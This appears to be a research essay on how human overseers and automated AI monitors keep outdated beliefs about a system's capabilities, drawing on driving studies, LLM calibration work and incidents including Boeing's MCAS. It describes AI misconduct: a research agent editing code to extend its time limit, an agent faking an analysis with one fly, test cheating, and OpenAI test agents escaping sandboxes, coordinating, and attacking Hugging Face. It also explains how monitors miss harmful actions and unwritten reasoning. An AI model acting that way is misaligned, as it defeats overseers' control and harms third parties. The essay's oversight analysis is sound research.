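More time with a system does not reliably help people who understand it poorly. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed drivers through six months with adaptive cruise control. Drivers with good knowledge improved, whether or not they were confident, but those with poor knowledge did not, and some got worse, including some in a highly confident group. In a simulator test at the end, drivers' scores on the knowledge questionnaire did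 not predict how they responded to unusual situations, though Carney and colleagues think the sample was probably too small to show a link. Even so, a better questionnaire score is only indirect evidence of safer driving.

### Expectations from elsewhere

People also carry over beliefs from other systems and from the news. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) put 16 drivers on a public highway near Gothenburg in a Volvo with two kinds of automation. The Level 2 system helped with steering, speed and distance, but drivers had to supervise it constantly. The Level 3 system drove by itself on suitable stretches, and drivers could stop paying attention until it signalled them to take over. In fact, a person hidden in the back of the car did the Level 3 driving. The drivers received written information and a detailed briefing before setting off.

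The researchers counted 64 errors in drives of about 45 minutes each. Some drivers tried to switch on Level 3 where it was not available, and others lost track of which system was on. The researchers compared each error with what the driver said at the time and in an interview afterwards. They traced 28 errors to misunderstandings of what the systems were for, 13 to experience with other cars, 12 to expectations from sources such as the media, and 11 to misplaced trust in particular situations. A display designed to make the driver's responsibilities clearer did not help much. Drivers made 33 errors with it and 31 with the older design.

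Some drivers overestimated the automation and others underestimated it. One thought Level 3 would work "anywhere, everywhere", although the briefing had limited it to certain highways. Others kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road while Level 3 was driving, as if it were only an assistant. All 16 had adaptive cruise control in their own cars, and some assumed the new systems worked in much the same way. An overseer who judges an upgraded agent by its predecessor makes a similar mistake.

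The counts are a poor guide to how common each error is, since five people made all 37 errors that involved doing something uncalled for. Novakazi and colleagues also assigned one main cause to each error, though they acknowledge that the causes overlap. Some drivers who kept supervising gave legal reasons. A driver may believe that a car can drive itself and still think the law holds her responsible, which is not a mistake about the car's capability.

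*Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) combines four studies, including a survey in four countries, into a more general account in which drivers' earlier experiences and beliefs influence which information they notice. If so, someone who thinks she already knows a system may overlook a notice that it has changed.

### Understanding and confidence after an update

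The closest evidence on software updates comes from cars that receive them over the air. In a 2023 simulator study, 96 drivers used cruise control that had gained either pedestrian detection or a traffic jam function. Their confidence in their understanding did not correspond to how well they understood the updated system. Kim (2024) extends this work in a University of Iowa dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, by examining what experience with the new system adds and how knowledge of the old one carries over.

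The effect of experience depended on the kind of system. Drivers with experience of a system that warns of collisions or intervenes to prevent them were more confident that they understood it than drivers without that experience, but they did not understand it better. Experience of a system that helps control the car as it drives was associated with better understanding, but not necessarily with more confidence.

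Pedestrian detection warns the driver and intervenes, while a traffic jam function helps control the car. The difference between them may come from how much the driver sees each system do. Pedestrian detection does nothing visible for most of a journey. A driver who sees it stop the car once learns that it can work, but not at what speeds or in what light it would fail. A traffic jam function works continuously while it is on, so the driver can watch it follow, slow down and stop. Kim's results do not test this explanation. Many dangerous abilities of AI agents are more like pedestrian detection, because agents seldom have occasion to use them. An engineer who sees an agent stay out of one locked folder may become more confident in her opinion without learning much about the agent.

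An experience may raise people's confidence without improving their understanding, as Kim found for collision systems. The confident people in a group may also understand no better than the hesitant ones. In either case, confidence is a bad test of whether an overseer's beliefs are up to date.

Suppose a company asks 100 operators whether they understand an updated agent, and 60 of them do. If 70% of those who understand it say yes, and so do 70% of those who don't, the company gets 42 correct yeses and 28 mistaken ones. Of the operators who said yes, 60% understand the agent, the same share as in the whole group, so the company has learned nothing by asking. If the figures were 90% and 20%, it would get 54 correct yeses and 8 mistaken ones, and 87% of the yeses would be correct. If the company doesn't know which case it is in, it would do better to ask operators what the agent does when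 it encounters a permission error.

False confidence may also help a stale belief persist, because an operator who feels sure about an update has less reason than an unsure one to read the release notes or try the system out. According to Kim's results, a brief, successful encounter with a new function can make an operator feel sure.

Kim also found that drivers understood a new system better where it shared features with the one they already knew, and had more difficulty where the two were inconsistent. Bansal and colleagues found that online workers had similar trouble when a more accurate AI began to make errors on new kinds of objects. Old knowledge is still useful after most updates, so it is hard to know when to stop relying on it.

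*A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates* (2023) proposes a way to measure how much an update changes a driver assistance system, because a substantial change may confuse drivers about what the system can do. The size of the change is probably not all that matters, since a complete redesign looks new, but a driver might easily miss one altered response in a system that otherwise behaves as it did last week. Drivers may not even know that their car has a particular function. *Do I have it?* examines how drivers come to know which assistance systems they own, and describes this as a question that earlier research on drivers' beliefs had overlooked.

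### Surprise and complacency

Pilots often discover that their beliefs about cockpit automation are wrong when it surprises them. In highly automated aircraft, pilots sometimes asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. In *Automation Surprises* (1997), Sarter, Woods and Billings argued that these surprises arise when a system acts without an immediate instruction from the crew and gives them little feedback, and the crew's mental model has gaps. For example, an autopilot may change mode by itself as the aircraft nears its target altitude and show the change only with a few letters on a display.

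*Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes in a review of earlier research that a surprise can be an unexpected action or the absence of an expected one. An overseer who underestimates a system is likely to see actions they didn't expect, while one who overestimates it is likely to wait for an action that never comes, like the pilot who expected the automatic throttle to activate.

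Dong and colleagues also drove 20 people along motorways near Eindhoven, asking them to imagine that the car was driving itself. A hidden driver controlled the car while the passengers watched animal videos on a tablet. In interviews afterwards, the passengers described moments of surprise even though the car had done nothing wrong. Surprise is therefore evidence that a system didn't match someone's expectations, which can happen without a malfunction.

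Surprise has several weaknesses as a way to correct beliefs. It comes only after the system has acted, which may be too late. It also requires somebody to be watching, and that person can explain the surprise away, as the operators at Shell's Moerdijk plant did when they took pressure swings to be normal for a start-up. Dong and colleagues cite an argument by Banks and Stanton that experienced users may be more prone to surprise than novices because their mental models are stronger. If that is right, long experience with one version of a system could be a disadvantage just after an update.

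People may also miss the evidence altogether. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 volunteers work on simplified flight tasks for four half-hour sessions. In their main experiment, the volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The system's reliability was constant but imperfect for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Volunteers with the varying system caught about 82% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant system caught about 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

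In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to monitor the automation, and they caught nearly all its failures whether or not its reliability varied. People could evidently see the failures, but they looked for them less when they had other work and the automation's reliability stayed constant, a tendency psychologists call complacency.

A complacent volunteer might have judged the automation's reliability correctly and decided that her attention was better spent elsewhere. But her complacency makes her more likely to miss evidence that the system has changed. If she has an independent 82% chance of catching each incident, she will notice a new kind of incident after it has happened 1.2 times on average. If the chance is 33%, it will have happened three times on average.

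Complacency also develops over longer periods. In a 2023 AAA Foundation study, described in AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*, 30 people who had never used vehicle automation were given cars with Level 2 systems. According to WKGC's *AAA Research Examines ADAS Use Over Time*, their attention to driving tended to drop after some weeks, but they also used the systems more when highway driving was less demanding. Part of the drop may therefore have been a sensible response to easier driving.

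### What people infer from an AI's answers

People can't try every use of a language model, so they guess what it can do from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral reasoning, and the participants gave 18,972 pairs of estimates.

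For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. When they did, wrong answers tended to have more effect than right ones. In a statistical model trained on the responses, the average chance of a changed belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If overseers react the same way, they will often not change their beliefs about an agent's other abilities after it unexpectedly succeeds at one task. For example, an engineer who sees her agent find a login may not ask whether it could also get round a spending limit.

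Vafa and colleagues then compared the beliefs that their statistical model predicted with what eight language models could do. They scored each belief as *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *b* is the person's estimate of the probability that the language model will answer correctly, *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and α is the weight on questions it gets wrong. Someone who gives both kinds of question equal weight (α = 1) should use the language model whenever *b* is at least 50%. If wrong answers matter 99 times as much (α = 99), they should use it only when *b* is at least 99%.

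At the 50% threshold, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1, and the small model Alpaca worst, with 0.466. At 99% the order reversed, with GPT-4 last at 0.379 and Alpaca first at 0.392. GPT-4's good answers had led people to expect success on questions that it then got wrong. The reversal is weak evidence by itself because the gap is small and is based on predicted beliefs for 500 sampled pairs of questions. People have also had several more years to get used to language models.

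A more capable model can do worse in practice if its user has the wrong belief about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and a better one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the weaker model will ask it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. If she sees the better model's successes and asks it about all three subjects equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

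### Checking an answer and growing surer of it

Looking for more evidence does not always correct people who doubt an AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

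GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers scored 74% without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. That group was small and was not randomly assigned, so its results show only that a good researcher could do much better than GPT-4 on these questions.

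After their research, the freelancers were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same was true of a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it.

Good research should lower confidence in wrong answers on average, even if it often turns up misleading support. Suppose a search finds support for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Someone who begins 75% confident in an answer should move up to 82% if she finds support and down to 43% if she does not. Across many wrong answers, her confidence should average 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 43%, or about 66%, which is below the 75% she started with. A rise suggests that people searched for the wrong things or gave supporting evidence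 too much weight. The freelancers' research was still somewhat useful, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

These people had an accurate belief about GPT-4's general reliability but still could not tell which of its answers were wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 directly and scored 71%, against 75% for the model alone. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which a participant got the question right even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had noticed contradictions in the model's answers, pieced together information by questioning it in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would help much less against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

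In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research organisation Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed specialists in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. An agent produced figures within the permitted margin, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly, which happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group.

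If the team had checked only the figures, they would have concluded that the agent could do the analysis. But reading the steps takes much longer. Passi and Singh describe another system whose five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An overseer with many such tasks to review will be tempted to look only at the answers.

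The biologists' expertise did not always help them predict what an agent would do. The lead researcher expected a brief prompt to make the agent explore more and so produce more text than a detailed one. In a small experiment, the detailed prompt produced more text. The team could correct the belief because they had tested it, which few users of an agent would think to do.

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of a system's capabilities and limits. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. Their fieldwork gives examples of this difficulty but does not measure it, and people whose job is to find an agent's mistakes are probably more suspicious than most.

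### From cruise control to AI agents

Most of this research is about why people trust weak automation too much, whereas someone overseeing AI may underestimate a strong system that keeps changing. Passi and Singh retell an example from 2024, when Sakana AI was testing an agent built to automate scientific research. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone relying on the limit to stop the agent would have underestimated its abilities.

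Underestimating a system also has different consequences in driving than in AI oversight. A driver who does not know that her car now detects pedestrians will brake for them herself, and nobody is worse off. But the storage company's engineer leaves her agent's deletions unchecked because she does not know that it can now find logins. Driving studies can show that people keep outdated beliefs about improved systems, but they provide little evidence of how much harm this does when overseers choose safeguards based on those beliefs.

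Complacency probably affects AI overseers too, because a person who has stopped looking will miss a new ability as easily as a new fault. Overseers probably also keep beliefs from weaker systems, as some of Novakazi's drivers did when they underestimated Level 3 automation. Forgetting is less certain to carry over, because the driving experiments tested only memory for limits. If drivers forget limits they never encounter, overseers might also forget abilities they have read about but never seen, such as a hacking skill described in a safety report.

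The freelancers' deference to GPT-4 could also lead people to underestimate a model's capabilities, because someone inclined to accept a capable model's answers may also accept its statement that it cannot do something. The experiments did not test this, but Recchia and colleagues raise a similar concern about evaluators who must judge whether a model's claim to be aligned is true.

Unlike drivers, AI overseers can read logs, consult colleagues and run tests, and they rarely have to decide within seconds. But an agent may change again before its overseer has got to know the current version. The drivers in Beggiato's road study needed about five drives to settle their beliefs, even though the car never changed.

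A more direct experiment would give professional overseers an agent to supervise, upgrade it without telling half of them, and record who tightens its permissions and when. The online game that Bansal and colleagues ran comes closest, since its AI improved halfway through. But that AI only became more accurate at a task the workers already knew how to check, whereas an upgraded agent may gain an ability its overseer has never thought to look for.

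## Automated overseers and the assumptions built into them

AI agents produce far more text than people can read. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports one researcher's view that people cannot realistically watch agents without more AI to help. Companies therefore use monitors, automated overseers that review another system's actions or reasoning. According to AISI, one frontier AI agent typically checks another by reading its actions and the text in which it plans. A monitor's beliefs about AI capabilities come from its builders' choices and from whatever its training data included about AI.

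### Where a monitor keeps its capability belief

Suppose the storage company uses a language model as a monitor to review its agent's work. The monitor learned about AI from training data that ends at a cutoff date. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), developers seldom make major updates to a released model, so it usually keeps the same cutoff until the next release. Developers can give the model recent documents to consult, but it may still mix outdated information into its answers. If the agent is newer than the monitor, the monitor's training data cannot describe it. Using a second copy of the agent as the monitor does not solve this, because nobody could have tested the finished model before its training data was collected.

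The monitor's instructions also contain part of the engineer's belief about what her agent can do. If she wrote them when the agent still gave up at permission errors, they may list risky deletions in the scratch folder but not the use of borrowed logins. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents describe the controls that enforce such rules, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the rules or keeps them up to date. Somebody may still do this work without the companies disclosing it.

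Engineers also tune monitors on behaviour they have already seen. AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its own tests of AI models. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. Such a check measures how well a monitor finds familiar kinds of cheating, but a new model may cheat in ways that the examples don't include.

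Finally, people decide what the monitor sees. The company in the Carlucci study excludes some kinds of code from monitoring, perhaps because its staff believe the agent could do little harm there. If the staff are wrong, a more capable monitor will not help, because it never receives that code.

### A threshold set on the old model

In an invented example, a monitor gives every action a suspicion score and raises an alert at 60 or above. Each month the agent takes 100,000 harmless actions, with an average score of 30, and 100 harmful ones, with an average of 73. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold is 1.3 standard deviations below the harmful average, so the monitor catches about 90% of harmful actions. The threshold is also 3 standard deviations above the harmless average, so only about 0.135% of harmless actions set off an alert.

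The company then upgrades the agent. The new model takes just as many harmful actions, but they look more like ordinary work and score 60 on average. Half of them now fall below the threshold.

| Per month | Old model, alert at 60 | New model, alert at 60 | New model, alert at 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 135 | 135 | about 4,460 |
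| All alerts | 225 | 185 | about 4,550 |

The false alarm rate has not changed, because harmless actions look the same as before. Staff will see fewer alerts and fewer confirmed incidents, and may well conclude that the new model behaves better. Their records would be consistent with that conclusion, since a model that took only 56 harmful actions a month, with the monitor catching 90% of them, would also produce 50 confirmed incidents.

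To tell these cases apart, the company needs to know what the monitor misses. It could have the new model carry out known harmful actions in a safe copy of the system and count how many the monitor flags, although the model might recognise the test and act differently.

Lowering the threshold to 47 would catch 90% of the harmful actions again, but it would produce 33 times as many false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 370 hours a month instead of 11. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for another, so to get its old performance back, the company needs a monitor that better distinguishes the new model's harmful actions from its harmless ones.

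### How well models predict their own success

A language model used as a monitor has to judge what another system could do. Researchers have more often asked models to judge their own abilities, which ought to be easier.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models from three families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell better than chance which tasks they were more likely to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models improved.

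In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them, and told it the result after each one it accepted. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, the ideal share, while GPT-4.1's acceptance rate had hardly changed. The models' decisions made sense given their estimates, so their losses came mainly from overestimating what they could do. On longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

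Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Blind Spots* (2026) found that newer ones were overconfident on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. A company that picks a small model as its monitor to save money should therefore be wary of asking the model whether it can do the job.

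How well a model predicts its own success depends partly on what it is asked. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were a comparatively unreliable guide to success. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and asked them about more than confidence, including their ability and the effort they expected to need. Expected effort was the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on tasks that called for looking up facts.

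Models can also underestimate their own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models expected tasks to take four to seven times longer than the tasks actually took, often estimating the minutes a human would need for work that took the model seconds. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human would need about four times as long as it would, so newer models do make some allowance for their speed. Both models in that study assumed that they were slightly faster than other frontier agents. A monitor with the same assumption would expect the agent it watches to be slightly slower than itself, and could overestimate how much time it has to stop a theft.

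### What models know about other models

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own results on nine evaluations, most of them about behaviour. For comparison, they asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They scored the predictions by their correlation with the real results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Models that saw the exact test questions reached 0.24 when predicting their own results and 0.28 when predicting those of AI agents in general. The models' answers about themselves apparently came from a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

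On the one evaluation of capability, the two correlations were 0.43 and 0.40. The average of other models' measured scores had a much higher correlation, 0.83, because models mostly score poorly on the same subjects. An overseer trying to predict a new model's weak subjects should therefore look at other models' test results before asking any model for a prediction. But correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A prediction could rank every subject correctly and still be 20 points too low on all of them, which is the kind of error to expect when the new model is better than its predecessors.

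Researchers still dispute whether models have special insight into themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained to predict it. It also describes a later objection that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted which of their own answers were right. This is mildly good news for monitoring, since a monitor may not be at much of a disadvantage when it watches a different model.

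Researchers have done very little to measure whether models hold outdated beliefs about what AI can do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI systems gave much the same estimate of that risk, although people disagree about it considerably. It judged the answer unlikely to be independent and left open whether such estimates follow measured capabilities.

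The closest evidence comes from forecasting. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to predict the dates of scientific advances that happened after each model's training data ended. All six tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for the older GPT-4o. In one example, the best score on a test of computer use was 79.6% in April 2026, and the researchers asked when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

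Some of this lateness may be a selection effect, because the main test covered only advances that had happened by March 2026. Leaving out advances that took longer than expected would make even a good forecaster look late on average. The study also tested predictions about the future, whereas a monitor needs to know what AI can do today. Still, a monitor whose training data ended a year ago has to forecast the present, and predicting advances too late would lead it to underestimate the agent.

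### Weaker monitors and stronger agents

A monitor is often weaker than the agent it watches, because it is older, cheaper or chosen as the more trustworthy model. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that weak models can judge strong ones in some settings but fail when the capability gap is too large.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured the capability gap between overseers and the systems they oversee in Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. It estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in four games, assuming that overseers could work up to the strongest system through models of intermediate strength. The estimated success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and they were lower for stronger systems.

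These results come from games played by models that are now old, so they do not give the catch rate of any real monitor. They do suggest that the kind of task matters greatly, and hiding flaws in code is closer to what a coding agent might do than debating is. They also mean that an overseer has to know the size of the gap between agent and monitor. When a company upgrades its agent but keeps the same monitor, the gap widens, and a pairing that looked safe on last year's ratings may no longer be safe.

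### When hard work leaves no written trace

Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. This works best if the agent cannot do difficult tasks without writing out its reasoning. AISI tested that assumption by giving models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

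Models seem to write out less of their reasoning as a side effect of being improved. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models could reason more without writing when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes had the same effect. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody had intended this. Customers are unlikely to find an unintended change in the release notes.

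A monitor built for the earlier models may treat a blank page as reassuring. Suppose 1% of tasks involve a harmful plan, and the agent would write such a plan down 95% of the time. If the monitor finds nothing in the text, the chance of a plan falls to about 0.05%. If a new agent writes such plans down only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 0.6%. The monitor has read the text correctly in both cases, but the second agent is 12 times as likely to be hiding something as the monitor's designers assumed. (These numbers are invented too.)

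A self-contained mathematics problem is also very different from a theft that takes hours and touches dozens of files. The theft would require the agent to act, and a monitor can read actions as well as reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. The experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether watching and controlling actions would be enough to prevent harm. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue to misbehaviour.

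Beliefs about a model's ability to solve problems without writing anything down go stale just as beliefs about its other capabilities do. AISI warned in May 2026 that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties it depends on. AISI then began tracking them. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

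### Monitors compared with people

An automated monitor doesn't get bored, so it avoids the complacency that made Parasuraman's volunteers miss faults. The engineer can also correct it quickly. Once she learns that her agent can use other logins, she can add a line to the monitor's instructions, and every copy will be checking for them within minutes. Retraining a team of human reviewers would take much longer, and some would probably slip back into old habits.

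But new instructions may not change everything the monitor assumes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) measured what year small open-weight models assume it is. It asked the models directly and also had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where the choice of "was" or "will" reveals the assumed year. Telling a model that it was a different year changed its stated answer 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by its verbs only 1.7% of the time. The study tested verb tense rather than beliefs about AI, and larger models may behave differently. Even so, the engineer would probably do better to tell her monitor to look for borrowed logins than to tell it that agents have improved.

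People seem better than language models at learning from a disappointing performance. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models both overestimated how well they would do at tasks such as trivia quizzes. Only the people adjusted their expectations when asked afterwards how they had done. Some models in Barkan's job experiment did learn from failure, but their earlier results stayed in their context. A monitor that starts each review afresh will have no information about an agent's surprising behavior in earlier reviews unless someone has arranged for it to keep a record.

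The larger difference is that copies of a monitor all make the same mistake. Suppose each of five human reviewers has an independent 30% chance of believing that the agent cannot use other logins. The chance that all five believe it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. For five copies of a monitor that has the same 30% chance of error, it is 30%. Human reviewers who sat through the same briefing are not fully independent, so their figure would be higher than 0.24%, but they have had different experiences and can argue with each other.

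The company could add a monitor from another developer. This should help with mistakes in the instructions if someone else writes the new ones, but it may help less with assumptions that come from training. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did, which suggests that models from different companies share much the same general beliefs about AI. If those beliefs are out of date, the second monitor may agree with the first because both hold them.

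## Accidents in which the overseer's picture was wrong

Experiments can show that people and monitors hold wrong beliefs about a system, but only records of real failures can show what those beliefs led to. Such records are rare because investigators need access to internal emails, alerts and logs. They exist for two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 by models that OpenAI was testing, and for four incidents in Anthropic's tests of Claude. In each case, someone in charge held a wrong belief, but only some of these beliefs were about what the system could do.

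### A flight control function that grew

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could tilt the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX feel exactly like the previous generation of 737s (Fortune, 2020). On each of two nearly new aircraft, a single faulty sensor activated MCAS when it should have stayed idle, and it pushed the nose down repeatedly. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

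Boeing had redesigned MCAS during development. Accounts usually say that the software could at first move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and that the final version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees. If MCAS acted twice and the pilots did not reverse it, the stabiliser could move by up to 5 degrees instead of 1.2. Anyone judging the danger of a sensor fault needed to know the 2.5-degree limit.

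*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on its 18-month inquiry, found that Boeing's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it and that pilots were uninformed about it. Boeing also did not share critical changes to MCAS with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. In its preliminary findings, the committee accused Boeing of concealing crucial information from the FAA and pilots, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

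The three parties therefore had different wrong pictures.

| Who | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA | MCAS was much as Boeing had first described it | Boeing had changed it in ways that mattered for safety |
| Airline pilots | Nothing, because they did not know MCAS existed | It could push the nose down repeatedly because of one bad sensor |
| Boeing | Pilots would react quickly if MCAS misfired | In a simulator, Boeing's own pilots had reacted slowly |

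The FAA's belief became outdated when Boeing changed MCAS, much as a customer's belief about an AI model becomes outdated when the provider changes the model behind an alias. Unlike the customer, the FAA had the legal power to demand the information. The pilots did not know about MCAS, so they had no outdated belief to correct. Boeing knew how far its own software could move the stabiliser but misjudged how pilots would respond.

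Boeing had evidence against its belief about how quickly pilots would react almost six years before the first crash. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a November 2012 email about a simulator session in which Boeing pilots took more than 10 seconds to react to a mistaken MCAS activation. One test pilot concluded that the condition could be catastrophic, according to Fortune.

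Correct beliefs might have prevented the crashes. The FAA had the authority to refuse certification until Boeing made MCAS safe against the failure of one sensor, and it had time to do so before March 2017. But the committee also judged the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and too deferential to Boeing, so a better-informed FAA might still have approved the design.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive. The aircraft kept flying, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash came about four months after the first. By then, regulators and pilots knew much more about MCAS than they had in October. Stale beliefs were probably a cause of the first crash, while failure to act on better information seems to have played a larger part in the second. Telling pilots about MCAS would have helped, but Boeing's own pilots were still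 slow to respond to it in the 2012 simulator session.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, which does not contradict the account of who was told what. The committee took that compliance as a sign that the rules were flawed, because an aircraft that met them had crashed twice in less than five months.

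### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a test it was running to correct its beliefs about a model's abilities. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them from reaching the internet and, in most cases, each other. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated".

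The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

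OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, says that the controls in the test environment reflected the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". The table shows when OpenAI staff received evidence that this understanding was wrong.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know of the board |
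| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and let the tests resume on 7 July |
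| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in the research environment | They began stopping the tests, and the next day linked the activity to Hugging Face |

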